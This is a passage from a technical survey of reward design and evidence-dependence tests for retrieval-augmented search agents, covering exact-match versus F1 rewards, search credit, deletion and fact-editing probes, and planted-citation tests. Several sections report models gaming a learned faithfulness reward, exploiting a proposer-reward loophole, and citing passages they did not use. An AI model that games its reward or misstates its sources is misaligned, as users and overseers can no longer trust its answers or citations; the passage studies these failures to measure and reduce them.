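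Small models are a good test because they rarely get an exact match at first. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue. They tried three rewards, each with three random seeds, which determine the order of the questions and the random choices in the attempts. The table gives average exact match across seven benchmarks for the best checkpoint within the first 180 training steps:

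| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| F1, with 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

All nine agents scored far above the untrained model's 9.2, and the best reached 35.2 with longer training. Agents trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest with every seed, even though the table reports exact-match scores.

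Jayadas and colleagues suggest that ties are the reason. Early in training, about 5% of attempts produced an exact match. If every attempt had a 5% chance, all five in a group would fail, and so tie, 77% of the time. The true share would be higher because some questions are harder than others. They didn't record how often groups tied, so this remains a hypothesis, but the exact-match reward produced the smallest training updates with every seed.

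Much of the deficit came from attempts that never reached an answer. On multi-hop questions, these made up 22.8% of attempts after exact-match training, 12.7% after F1 training and 5.0% with the extra 0.1. Among attempts that finished after two searches, agents trained on exact match were slightly more accurate than the others. With an exact-match reward, an agent gains little by finishing unless it can get the answer exactly right.

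The ranking of the rewards is uncertain. If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last with all three seeds about 4% of the time, and at least one of the rewards would come last with all three about 11% of the time. The researchers also picked each checkpoint using the benchmarks they report. With longer training, one exact-match agent overtook the corresponding agent trained on F1 with the extra 0.1.

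Results from larger models conflict. Song and colleagues found that the correct answer appeared in 60.6% of responses after F1 training but only 39.7% after exact-match training. Nearly all of that gap came from two of their three datasets. On the third, HotpotQA, the figures were 65.4% and 62.0%. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that plain F1 training collapsed because the agent stopped giving answers. With small penalties for failing to search or to answer, F1 did better than exact match. Jayadas and colleagues' agents didn't collapse this way even without such penalties, and nobody has explained what triggers the collapse.

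### A bonus for finding the answer string

A natural way to improve the signal is to reward useful searches as well as right answers. In their 2025 study of reward design, Jin and colleagues gave an attempt with a wrong final answer a bonus of 0.1 if any retrieved passage contained the right one. They did this for two model sizes and two training methods:

| Model and method | Average exact match without the bonus | With the bonus |
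|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The bonus helped slightly in one case and hurt in three, and larger bonuses made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the answer reward is enough, since a search that finds the right information makes a correct answer more likely. They also suggest that rewarding the answer string may push the agent away from the searches it would otherwise learn. Spurious evidence, which also earns the bonus, could have this effect.

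In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in a controlled comparison on three base models, that the simplest outcome reward matched or beat more elaborate ones in most settings. They also found that rewarding individual steps sometimes over-corrected the agent's behaviour.

### Credit for the search that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They built 14,000 questions from facts in Wikipedia and kept a record of the passages that support each step. All their agents started from the same model, Qwen3-4B, and trained on the same questions, with F1 as the reward for the answer. This let them compare three ways of measuring a search's progress:

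- Evidence coverage is the share of the question's steps for which the agent has retrieved the supporting passages.
- Coverage with prerequisites counts a step only once the agent has also found the evidence for the steps before it.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved passage contains the final answer.

One of their questions asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The agent found a page identifying the king as Naratheinkha and another placing Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but none showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Its coverage was 2/3, or 1/3 if a fact counts only when the facts it depends on were also found.

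The researchers also varied where the credit went. In one version, they added a quarter of the progress score to the reward for the whole attempt. In the other, they compared each search with the searches at the same step in other attempts, and gave credit only to the words of the query. Searches that found less new evidence than average received negative credit. As a control, they shuffled these credits among attempts at the same question, so that the amounts stayed the same but no longer matched the searches that had earned them. Average F1 across seven benchmarks was 51.25 with the answer reward alone, and as follows with the additional credit:

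| Measure of progress | Added to the whole attempt | Given to the search | Shuffled among searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 | Not tested |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

Coverage credit added 4.8 points on multi-hop questions but only 1.2 on single-hop ones. The shuffled control shows that an agent learns more when the credit goes to the right search. With answer match, shuffled credit was worse than no credit.

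Applying this method to the Cheong question shows what changes. In three of the five attempts, suppose that the first search finds Cheong's page, which covers half of the evidence. In the other two, it finds nothing. This table gives the push on the words of that first query, leaving out an adjustment that the researchers make for its length:

| Attempt | From the answer's F1 | From the search | Total |
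|---|---|---|---|
| Both pages, "New Jersey" | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Neither page, "New Jersey" | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Both pages, "Rutgers, New Jersey" | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Cheong's page only, "New York" | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Neither page, "California" | −1.6 | −0.5 | −2.1 |

Training now reinforces the query that preceded the lucky guess much less than the query that led to a supported answer. The final answer keeps its full reward in both cases, so the agent still learns to guess "New Jersey".

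In Huang and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of search credit came from questions where the answer reward was already teaching the agent something. F1 was 54.02 when they applied coverage credit only to groups in which the answers' scores differed, and 52.07 when they applied it only to groups in which all the answers scored the same.

In a check of what the agents retrieved for 1,200 separate questions, mean coverage rose from 27.5% with the answer reward alone to 32.0% with coverage credit. The agent trained with coverage credit made only slightly more searches (2.55 per question instead of 2.45). At the same level of coverage, the two agents had similar F1 scores. The credit seems to have taught the agent to find more evidence, but there is little sign that the agent used the evidence better.

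The agent still found all the evidence for only 167 of the 1,200 questions, up from 142, and none of it for 551. The test was also not entirely new to the agents, since 507 of the questions shared some evidence with the training set.

The table has one score for each training method, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gain. In Jayadas and colleagues' experiments with a much smaller model, changing only the random seed moved the average by three to five points. Larger agents can be steadier, and one with 7 billion parameters varied by only 0.4 points over three runs. The gain from coverage credit also appeared on all seven benchmarks. *Clearing the FoG* reports a similar result for knowledge graphs, where a reward for retrieving evidence improved both coverage and accuracy.

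### How both results can be right

Jin and colleagues' bonus doesn't reward a search that finds Cheong's page, because the page doesn't contain "New Jersey", but it does reward one that finds the passage about a lawn ornament store in Wayne, New Jersey. Evidence coverage rewards only the first search.

They also gave credit to individual searches rather than to the whole attempt. Under exact match, a bonus of 0.1 for the whole attempt would raise the advantage of "Rutgers, New Jersey" from −0.73 to only −0.60, so training would still discourage two good searches. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that how credit is assigned matters more than the choice of measure. Coverage and answer match did equally well when the bonus went to the whole attempt, and coverage did better only when the credit went to individual searches.

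But this can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues' whole-attempt bonus for answer match still improved F1 by 1.4 points. One remaining difference is that they gave the bonus for both right and wrong answers, while Jin and colleagues gave it only for wrong ones, which narrows the gap in reward between success and failure. Huang and colleagues didn't test that restriction in any of their 13 training conditions.

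The training questions differed too. More than half of Huang and colleagues' questions required three or four steps, while Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions usually need only one or two searches. The explanation that the answer reward already teaches good searching is more plausible for short searches, because fewer things can go wrong between a good query and a correct answer.

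### Does the reasoning follow the passages?

An agent can retrieve the right passages without reasoning from them. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the passages from each search and the reasoning that the agent wrote next. Claude judged whether the reasoning drew on the passages and was consistent with them. On HotpotQA, 56.4% of Search-R1's reasoning and 58.6% of ReSearch's passed. On Natural Questions, the figures were 68.5% and 70.7%.

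An agent can fail the judge's test even when it used the evidence. When the researchers tested the version of Search-R1 with a format reward on HotpotQA, only 23.6% of its reasoning passed, yet its exact match was almost unchanged, at 43.6 compared with 43.3. It often went straight from the search results to its next query without discussing them. An agent can take a name from a passage and search for it without explaining why, so the judge's score measures what the agent wrote, not everything it used. A pass also doesn't prove that the answer depended on the passage, so other researchers intervene directly, for example by planting citations.

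Xu and colleagues then added a small reward for reasoning that follows the passages. Claude was too slow and expensive to use throughout training, so they trained a smaller model to imitate an earlier Claude model's judgments. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the ones above:

| Search-R1 | Reasoning that follows the passages, HotpotQA | Seven-benchmark average | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
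| Answer reward only | 61.4% | 60.8% | 43.1 |
| With the faithfulness reward | 71.8% | 69.7% | 44.7 |

The model that produced these scores also supplied the reward, so the agent may partly have learned to write reasoning that this model scores highly. The researchers saw signs of this when they applied the reward from the start of training. The average faithfulness score rose to 76.6%, but exact match was only 43.3. They got the better result in the table by training on answers alone for the first pass through the data and then phasing in the new reward.

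It is also unclear whether more faithful reasoning caused the gain in accuracy. On Natural Questions, the faithfulness score rose by 17 points, but exact match rose by less than half a point. Of the seven benchmarks, 2WikiMultihopQA had the largest gain in exact match, about four points, but its faithfulness score rose by only half a point.

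## How can one test whether an answer depended on the evidence?

If a model remembers the correct answer, its answer will agree with accurate passages even if it ignored them, so researchers test whether the answer depended on the passages by changing the model's input.

### Asking without any passages

The simplest test is a closed-book test, which gives the model the question without the passages. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly this way. The test needs no evidence labels.

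Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, used it to choose the model that would write the final answers in their search system. Their 3,869 questions came from five benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives exact match without retrieval and for a single agent that could search:

| Model | No retrieval | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36.65 | 37.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.58 | 31.38 |

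Search added nearly 13 points for Qwen3-32B but less than one for DeepSeek, assuming both DeepSeek scores are for the same version. DeepSeek's score with search is therefore very weak evidence that it used the passages. It may still have used them, since they could have supplied answers it would otherwise have recalled, or corrected some answers while introducing errors in others.

Qwen3-32B got 59% as many answers right without passages as it did with search, so memory could account for more than half of its correct answers. Cai and colleagues chose the model because they took its low closed-book score to confirm that its correct answers depend on retrieved evidence, but the score doesn't establish that.

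They had already removed 256 questions that their agent answered without searching, reasoning that it could answer them from memory. DeepSeek could still answer more than a third of the rest. Whether an agent chooses to search therefore doesn't reliably show whether it needs to.

Some correct closed-book answers are guesses. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tries to separate these from memorised facts, using 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. Six models answered from the questions alone and got 11.2% right on average, ranging from 9.1% for Claude Haiku to 15.2% for GPT-5. About 3 points of this average came from chance on yes-or-no and other two-option questions, and the paper attributes the other 8 to memorisation.

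The split is approximate, because a model can also recall the answer to a yes-or-no question or guess a likely answer to an open one. One can correct yes-or-no scores for chance. A model that can answer a share k of the questions without guessing, and guesses on the rest, gets k + (1 − k)/2 right on average, so a score of 60% suggests that it can answer about 20% without guessing.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* also concludes that for models scoring above 80% with the documents, the additional 70 points or more represent genuine comprehension. But a closed-book test rules out only answers that need no document. A model also needs the document to find an answer by matching keywords or by picking the only name of the right type.

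If a model answers correctly closed-book, it can do without the evidence, but it may still have used the evidence when it had it. A wrong closed-book answer suggests that the model needed something from the passages, but doesn't show that it used them in the intended way.

### Removing the evidence

A deletion test removes only the passage that should support the answer. If a model still answers that Sang-Wook Cheong works in New Jersey without the passage on Rutgers, it didn't need that passage. The answer may have come from the model's training, a guess or another source, such as the page about the history of Rutgers. If the answer changes, the passage probably affected it.

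*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example of how a system should respond when a passage it needs is removed. One passage says that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum, and another gives her birthplace. Two systems were asked where the museum's founder was born, and both answered "Bellhaven". After the researchers removed the birthplace passage, the system they had trained replied that the evidence identified the founder but not her birthplace.

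The paper also lists edits that should not change the answer, such as paraphrasing a passage or inserting irrelevant text. These controls are necessary because, if a model changes its answer after any kind of edit, a change after a deletion is weak evidence that it used the deleted passage.

Without evidence labels, researchers can test whether an answer depended on the documents the model cites by deleting them. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) ran a model on all its retrieved documents, then without the ones it had cited, and then with only those. Removing the cited documents lowered exact match by more than 24 points on all three benchmarks, so many answers needed them. But the average doesn't show which answers did, or whether the model used the documents properly, because deleting a passage also deletes the keywords and names that a shortcut relies on. For multi-hop questions, the DiRe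 probe partly addresses this problem by removing each supporting fact in turn.

Search agents are harder to test because they write notes as they go. An agent may already have noted from a passage that Rutgers is in New Jersey, so deleting the passage just before it answers changes nothing. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the retrieved passages, kept the agent's searches and reasoning, and checked whether the agent still gave the same answer. This tests only whether the final step depended on the passages. In checks that also removed the reasoning, or that generated both answers in the same way, the results agreed with the standard test 93% to 96% of the time.

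Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may also change because the missing search results make the input unlike the training data. The DiRe probe has the same limitation.

### Changing a fact in the evidence

Replacing a fact avoids the gap and gives a specific new answer to look for. If an edited passage places Rutgers in Ohio and the model switches from "New Jersey" to "Ohio", the new answer almost certainly came from the passage. But this doesn't show that the model connected Cheong to Rutgers, since a model that picks the only state in the text would also switch.

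Editing the evidence can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer, so researchers sometimes measure the probabilities instead. *Search From the Start* (2026) changed Albert Einstein's birth year in the evidence from 1879 to 1889 and tested whether this increased a model's preference for 1889. The paper's own model, whose pre-training included search, did worse without supplied evidence but was better at predicting the answer that supplied evidence supported, especially when the evidence was false.

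Cheng and colleagues took questions that a search agent had searched for and answered correctly, then replaced facts in the retrieved text. Across two datasets and two model sizes, agents that were only instructed to search kept their original answer 6.1% to 8.5% of the time, while agents trained with Search-R1's method kept it 4.6% to 5.8% of the time. Answers reached through search thus usually changed with the text, and did so slightly more often after training. This version of Search-R1 also gave a bonus for answering directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer-only rewards.

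A changed answer doesn't guarantee that the original answer had proper support. Cheng and colleagues also trained an agent to rely on its evidence, and it kept the original answer only about 3% of the time. In separate samples, human judges found that the evidence supported 84% of the agent's correct answers.

### When false evidence replaces a right answer

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, studied the questions for which memory competes most directly with the text, because the model already knows the answer. For each question, they did the following:

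1. Ask the model without any documents, and note whether it is right.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the correct one, and edit the single statement containing the answer so that it supports the false one.
3. Place that statement near the beginning, middle or end of its passage.
4. Ask the question again with the documents, under one of two instructions. The strict one makes the documents the primary source of truth even if they appear mistaken. The soft one tells the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts.

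The misleading rate is the share of previously correct answers that the model replaces with the chosen false answer. A response that mentions both the false and the correct answer doesn't count. In one case, a model correctly answered "Tomb Raider" and was then given a passage edited to support "Uncharted". It kept its answer under the soft instruction but switched under the strict one.

The researchers tested 15 systems and gave them fixed documents, so the search agents couldn't look for better ones. These are the misleading rates on TriviaQA, averaged over the three positions:

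| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Across TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA, the strict instruction raised the average rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points. A high rate under that instruction means that the model is relying on the evidence as instructed, even though this makes its answers less accurate when the evidence is false. A low rate under the soft instruction doesn't mean that the model ignored the document, since it may have read the statement and rejected it.

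The search agents had the highest rates even when they were free to prefer their own knowledge. Training them to search may have made them rely more on supplied text. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare each agent with the model it started from, and each system's rate was calculated on a different set of questions.

Search-R1 adopted the false answer only about half the time under the strict instruction, although it had kept its original answer only about 5% of the time in Cheng and colleagues' test. One likely reason for the difference is that *RAG-Stress* used only questions the model could answer from memory. The tests also measure different outcomes, because an agent can abandon its original answer without adopting the planned false one.

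A separate test with 500 TriviaQA questions and two 8-billion-parameter models confirmed that the edits caused the errors. The models gave the chosen false answer 50.5% to 64.5% of the time with edited passages, depending on the model and the instruction, and at most 0.3% of the time with unedited ones. These rates for edited passages are much higher than in the main test. For example, Llama-3-8B was misled 64.5% of the time under the strict instruction, compared with about 38% in the main test. Because the rates depend heavily on the questions and the set-up, they are better for comparing conditions than for describing a model.

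In the same test, the strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for one model and 9.7 for the other. It did not detectably help with questions the models had got wrong closed-book. Given unedited evidence, the models answered 70% to 73% of those questions correctly under either instruction.

The position of the false statement also mattered. These are the average misleading rates for all 15 systems under the strict instruction:

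| Dataset | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.4% | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| HotpotQA | 35.8% | 32.8% | 41.3% |
| SearchQA | 29.3% | 26.9% | 35.0% |

The small difference between the beginning and the middle may be due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 questions and two models, the end was worse than the middle by 10.9 and 9.6 points under the strict instruction. The beginning and the middle didn't differ significantly, and no positions did under the soft instruction. An edited statement that doesn't change the answer in the middle of a passage might change it at the end, so a negative result from a single position is weak evidence that the model relied on memory.

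Edits can also fail because they are badly made. People checked 1,000 of the edited passages, and 88.1% met all the criteria, such as supporting the false answer and not containing the correct one. The instruction had about the same effect when only the approved edits were used.

### Replacing everything familiar

After a single edit, most of the passage remains familiar, so the model can still recall the original answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these familiar cues by replacing all the names, numbers and dates in a document with invented ones. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions each, and creates ten fictitious versions of every document. Rules keep the content consistent. For example, if an article reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up.

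Doing this well takes a lot of work. A language model drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking and correcting them.

All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions, so it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors.

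Direct recall caused few of the models' errors on reasoning questions about the fictitious documents. If the models had been recalling answers instead of reading, many of their wrong answers would have been the real ones, such as the true date of an event that the document has moved to another year. Tighidet and colleagues found this in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures, depending on the model.

This doesn't rule out recall on the original documents. With every name replaced, little is left to remind a model of the real answer. A model that had recalled the answer to the factual version might have to work out the answer to the fictitious one and make an ordinary mistake, so its score would fall without the real answer appearing. The low rate is evidence against models giving remembered answers that contradict the text, but not against memory helping them when the text is familiar.

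Two other results suggest that memory affects accuracy in more than one way. On questions whose answers stayed the same in the fictitious documents, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. If unfamiliar names made the text harder to read, accuracy should have dropped on these questions too, though they may also differ from the others in other ways. As the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered. Documents that mix real names with false facts may be especially difficult because they contradict facts the model learned in training.

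### Planting words to move a citation

A model can depend on its evidence and still cite a passage it didn't use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, which points to a passage that supports the statement, from a faithful one, which points to a passage the model actually used. They estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Citations can be unfaithful through post-rationalization, which means producing an answer first and then attaching a plausible source.

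Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated their probe with an additional control. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. They run the model again and check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

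For example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The control is to run the model on the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

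P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 citations (14.0%) moved to the altered passage. The control is 0 of 371, because without the planted words the input is identical to the original, for which the model had not cited that passage. Planting therefore accounts for all 14.0 points.

Another version of the probe shows why the control matters. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. Without planting, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases, because they had chosen passages that it already cited. With planting, it cited the passage in 58 cases, or 84%, so planting lowered the rate by 15.9 points. Without the control, the 84% would seem to show that citations almost always follow planted words. When they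 counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, 9 of 69 moved to the altered passage, against 0 in the control. This effect of 13.0 points is close to the main result.

### Does answer training improve citations?

Khan and Bhuyan used the main version of the probe to compare three search agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from. The table gives the percentage of citations that moved. The control was zero throughout.

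| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. R-Search, whose reward also covers steps of its search, did significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. This is consistent with the agents' rewards, none of which depends on whether a citation is faithful.

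The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. The 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so a large improvement is unlikely but a useful one is still possible.

All the models received the same five passages, and the agents couldn't search. This keeps retrieval differences out of the comparison, but it also means the agents were tested in a different setting from the one they trained for. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The models' rates therefore cover somewhat different questions, and agents that choose their own passages might cite them differently.

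Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for a moved citation. After planting, the altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation applies.

Even if the second citation is a mistake, it doesn't prove that the first was unfaithful. The model may have learned Ledger's role from the first passage, then chosen a citation in the second run by matching words. A citation that doesn't change also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, because the model could remember the answer and still recognise the best source. The probe is better evidence that citations respond to matching words than of where an answer came from.

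### The same information in two worlds

A matched-worlds test detects answers that are right by luck by making the correct answer depend on a fact the model hasn't yet seen. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models a small table of candidates and asked whether exactly one met all the conditions. One relevant value was missing, but the model could look it up with a single tool call. Bronder told the models that a missing value was unknown, not false.

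Suppose that candidate A meets every condition, and candidate B meets every condition except possibly one, for which the value is missing. If B fails that condition, A is the right answer. If B passes, both candidates qualify, and the right response is that no unique answer exists. The model has the same information in both cases until it looks up the value. If it answers "A" without doing so, it is right only in the first case, and its answer is unsupported in both.

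This lets a program identify unsupported answers without knowing the missing entry's real value. The program tries each possible value, and if the correct answer changes, the model needed to look up the entry before answering.

In 64 cases that required the missing value, Qwen3-32B gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. It was correct in 54 cases (84%) but had support for its answer in only 43 (67%). Bronder then used a program that detected unsupported answers and supplied the missing value. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 lucky ones, which now had support.

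A larger experiment tested whether the new information itself caused such corrections. Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 first attempts. Bronder restarted each of these from the point where the model had answered, and supplied one of three tool responses that differed by a single character:

| Tool response | Result |
|---|---|
| A value that contradicts the answer | The model withdrew all 33 answers |
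| A value that supports the answer | It kept all 33 |
| No value | It kept all 33 |

An extra turn without information changed nothing, so the corrections depended on the evidence. A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the missing value in all 512 of its attempts, so there were no unsupported answers to test. Both models worked on artificial tables with few possible values, so the results don't show how often search agents answer without support.

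The same design could work for retrieval, and it would resemble training on pairs of documents that give different answers. A researcher could build two corpora in which Cheong's page is identical but the page on his university names a different state in each. Counting a question as correct only if the agent succeeds in both corpora would remove most of the credit it gets by luck.

### Which test detects which shortcut

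The table also includes the paired-document tests, which measure what a retriever prefers before any reader is involved.

| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Questions and answers | Questions the model can answer from memory or by guessing | Whether it used memory when it had passages; shortcuts within the passages |
| Deletion | Evidence labels or the model's own citations | Answers that don't need the deleted passage | Keyword and answer-type shortcuts that use the deleted passage |
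| DiRe probe | Labels for every supporting fact | Disconnected reasoning | Faulty reasoning that needs all the facts |
| Paired documents | Documents that differ in one property | A retriever's preference for matching words, position or an expected answer | How the reader uses the passages |
| Edited fact | A plausible false answer and a checked edit | Memory that overrides the text | Shortcuts that would also find the false answer |
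| Fictitious document | Consistent replacements for all names and numbers | Accuracy that depends on familiar content | Why accuracy falls |
| Planted text | Answers with citations, and a control without planting | Citations that follow matching words | Where the original answer came from |
| Matched worlds | Two possible values for a fact the model hasn't seen | Lucky answers given before the evidence | Shortcuts the model uses once it has the evidence |

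## Which changes in training reduce shortcuts?

Researchers can use deletion tests and similar comparisons to choose labels, questions or rewards for training, as well as to test a finished model. But a model may learn to pass the test it trains on without using evidence any better, so the most informative results come from measures not used in training.

### A few evidence labels

The most direct remedy is to mark the evidence in some of the training examples. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, argue that a model needs at least some of these evidence labels to learn to find evidence. They give the example of film reviews, where the word "horror" predicts a negative review because horror films tend to get poorer ratings. No expert would mark the word as evidence that the reviewer disliked the film, but a model can't learn this from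 "positive" and "negative" labels alone, because the word does help predict those labels.

Their method combines many class labels with a few evidence annotations. For a text x with class y and evidence e, they split the probability into two factors:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

All the examples train the first factor, and only the annotated ones train the second. The two share a language model, so the class labels also help with finding evidence. In the main test, 25,000 reviews had class labels and 1,200 had marked evidence. Evidence F1 measures agreement with the words that people marked:

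| Training labels | Evidence F1 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class only (evidence = the words with most attention) | 27.7 | 93.1% |
| Evidence only | 42.6 | Not applicable |
| Both | 45.4 | 93.3% |

The annotations greatly improved the evidence but left accuracy almost unchanged. With a little over 100 annotations, the method already did significantly better than the best method without evidence labels.

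However, a separate component picks out the evidence after the classifier has read the whole review, so the classifier can still rely on "horror". The method gives people evidence to check but doesn't remove the shortcut. The argument that evidence labels are needed is also strongest for tasks like this one, with only two possible answers. In question answering, a distinctive answer rules out far more irrelevant text.

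### Labels from leaving passages out

DistDR keeps evidence that lets its reader answer correctly. Asai and colleagues instead look for passages that the reader can't answer without. They run a trained reader once for each retrieved passage, leaving out a different passage each time. If the reader fails only when a particular passage is missing, that passage becomes a positive example. If it succeeds only when a particular passage is missing, that passage was misleading it and becomes a negative example.

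Removing one passage at a time to see whether the reader's answer changes finds only some of the evidence. When two passages both support the answer, removing either one doesn't change it, so neither gets a label. The same happens when the reader has memorized the answer. Asai and colleagues therefore use the passages that do get labels, together with gold passages from Natural Questions, to train a second model that labels the rest. From the question, the correct answer and one passage, it predicts whether the passage supports the answer. In a human check, 95% of its labels were right, and it often rejected passages that contained the answer string only by coincidence.

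The final reader learns to produce the answer and to predict these labels, but it has to predict them without seeing the answer. Its loss is

L = L_answer + λ L_evidence

with λ set to 0.5 for question answering. Exact match rose from 48.3 to 49.8 on Natural Questions and from 67.2 to 67.8 on TriviaQA. Accuracy on the claims in FaVIQ-Ambig, for which answer matching is impossible, rose from 64.3% to 65.7%.

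The gains are modest, and the 95% figure describes the labels, not how the reader uses them. Asai and colleagues' analysis suggests that the reader learned to focus on more relevant passages, but a test that changes the passages and checks the answer would be stronger evidence.

### Questions that need all their evidence

Another approach is to change the questions or documents so that shortcuts stop working. Just adding misleading text can fail. For example, Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) uses a causal model to separate the effect of disconnected reasoning on an answer from the effect of genuine multi-hop reasoning.

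*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates questions meant to require all their evidence. One language model, the proposer, writes the questions, and a search agent trains on them with an ordinary reward for the final answer. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewarded the proposer for questions that the agent found difficult. When Qian and colleagues reproduced Dr. Zero with a 3-billion-parameter model, the proposer labelled 20,201 questions as multi-hop but had searched for further evidence for only one. For 96.4% of the 20,201 questions, the proposer's starting passage already contained the answer.

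Dr. Free gives the proposer a chain of facts from a knowledge graph, such as Cheong's employer and that employer's state, with a Wikipedia passage for each step. After the proposer writes a question q with answer A, a frozen language model π scores the answer's tokens a_1 to a_n in a given context c:

ℓ(A | q, c) = (1/n) Σ_t log π(a_t | q, c, a_1 … a_{t−1})

The question's gain is the score with all the passages minus the best score with any partial context b:

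g = ℓ(A | q, all passages) − max_b ℓ(A | q, b)

The partial contexts are an empty context, the starting passage, the results of one search with the question, and each step's passage by itself. The reward is 3 tanh(max(0, g)/3), where g is the gain, so it is zero when the gain is negative and levels off at 3 when the gain is large. A question also has to pass checks on its format and on where the answer appears.

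Here are two questions with invented probabilities, treating each answer as a single token. The second is about a scientist at a little-known university whose page mentions several states.

| Context | Cheong question | Less familiar university |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No passages | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Scientist's page, or one search | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| University's page | 0.40 | 0.10 |
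| Gain | log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 | log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 |
| Reward | 0.40 | 1.87 |

The gain on the Cheong question is small because a model that has memorized where Rutgers is doesn't need the second page. In a real example from the paper, a chain from Hypatima to the Macquarie River, the gain fell from 9.75 to −0.12 once the comparison included individual passages, because one passage alone made the answer slightly more likely than all of them together.

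Subtracting the best partial context also avoids rewarding a passage just because it contains the answer string. A reward based on the string alone would favor the passage about a lawn ornament store in Wayne, New Jersey, but with the subtraction, there is no gain when a single passage gives away the answer.

The partial contexts don't include pairs of passages, so a three-step question could earn a high reward even if one of its steps is unnecessary.

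Agents built on the 3-billion-parameter model and trained with Dr. Free averaged an exact match score of 37.5 across seven benchmarks. The average was 34.3 when the proposer used the same chains but was rewarded for difficulty. Removing the comparison with the starting passage from Dr. Free's reward left a large loophole, and the average fell to 31.6, below the result for the difficulty reward.

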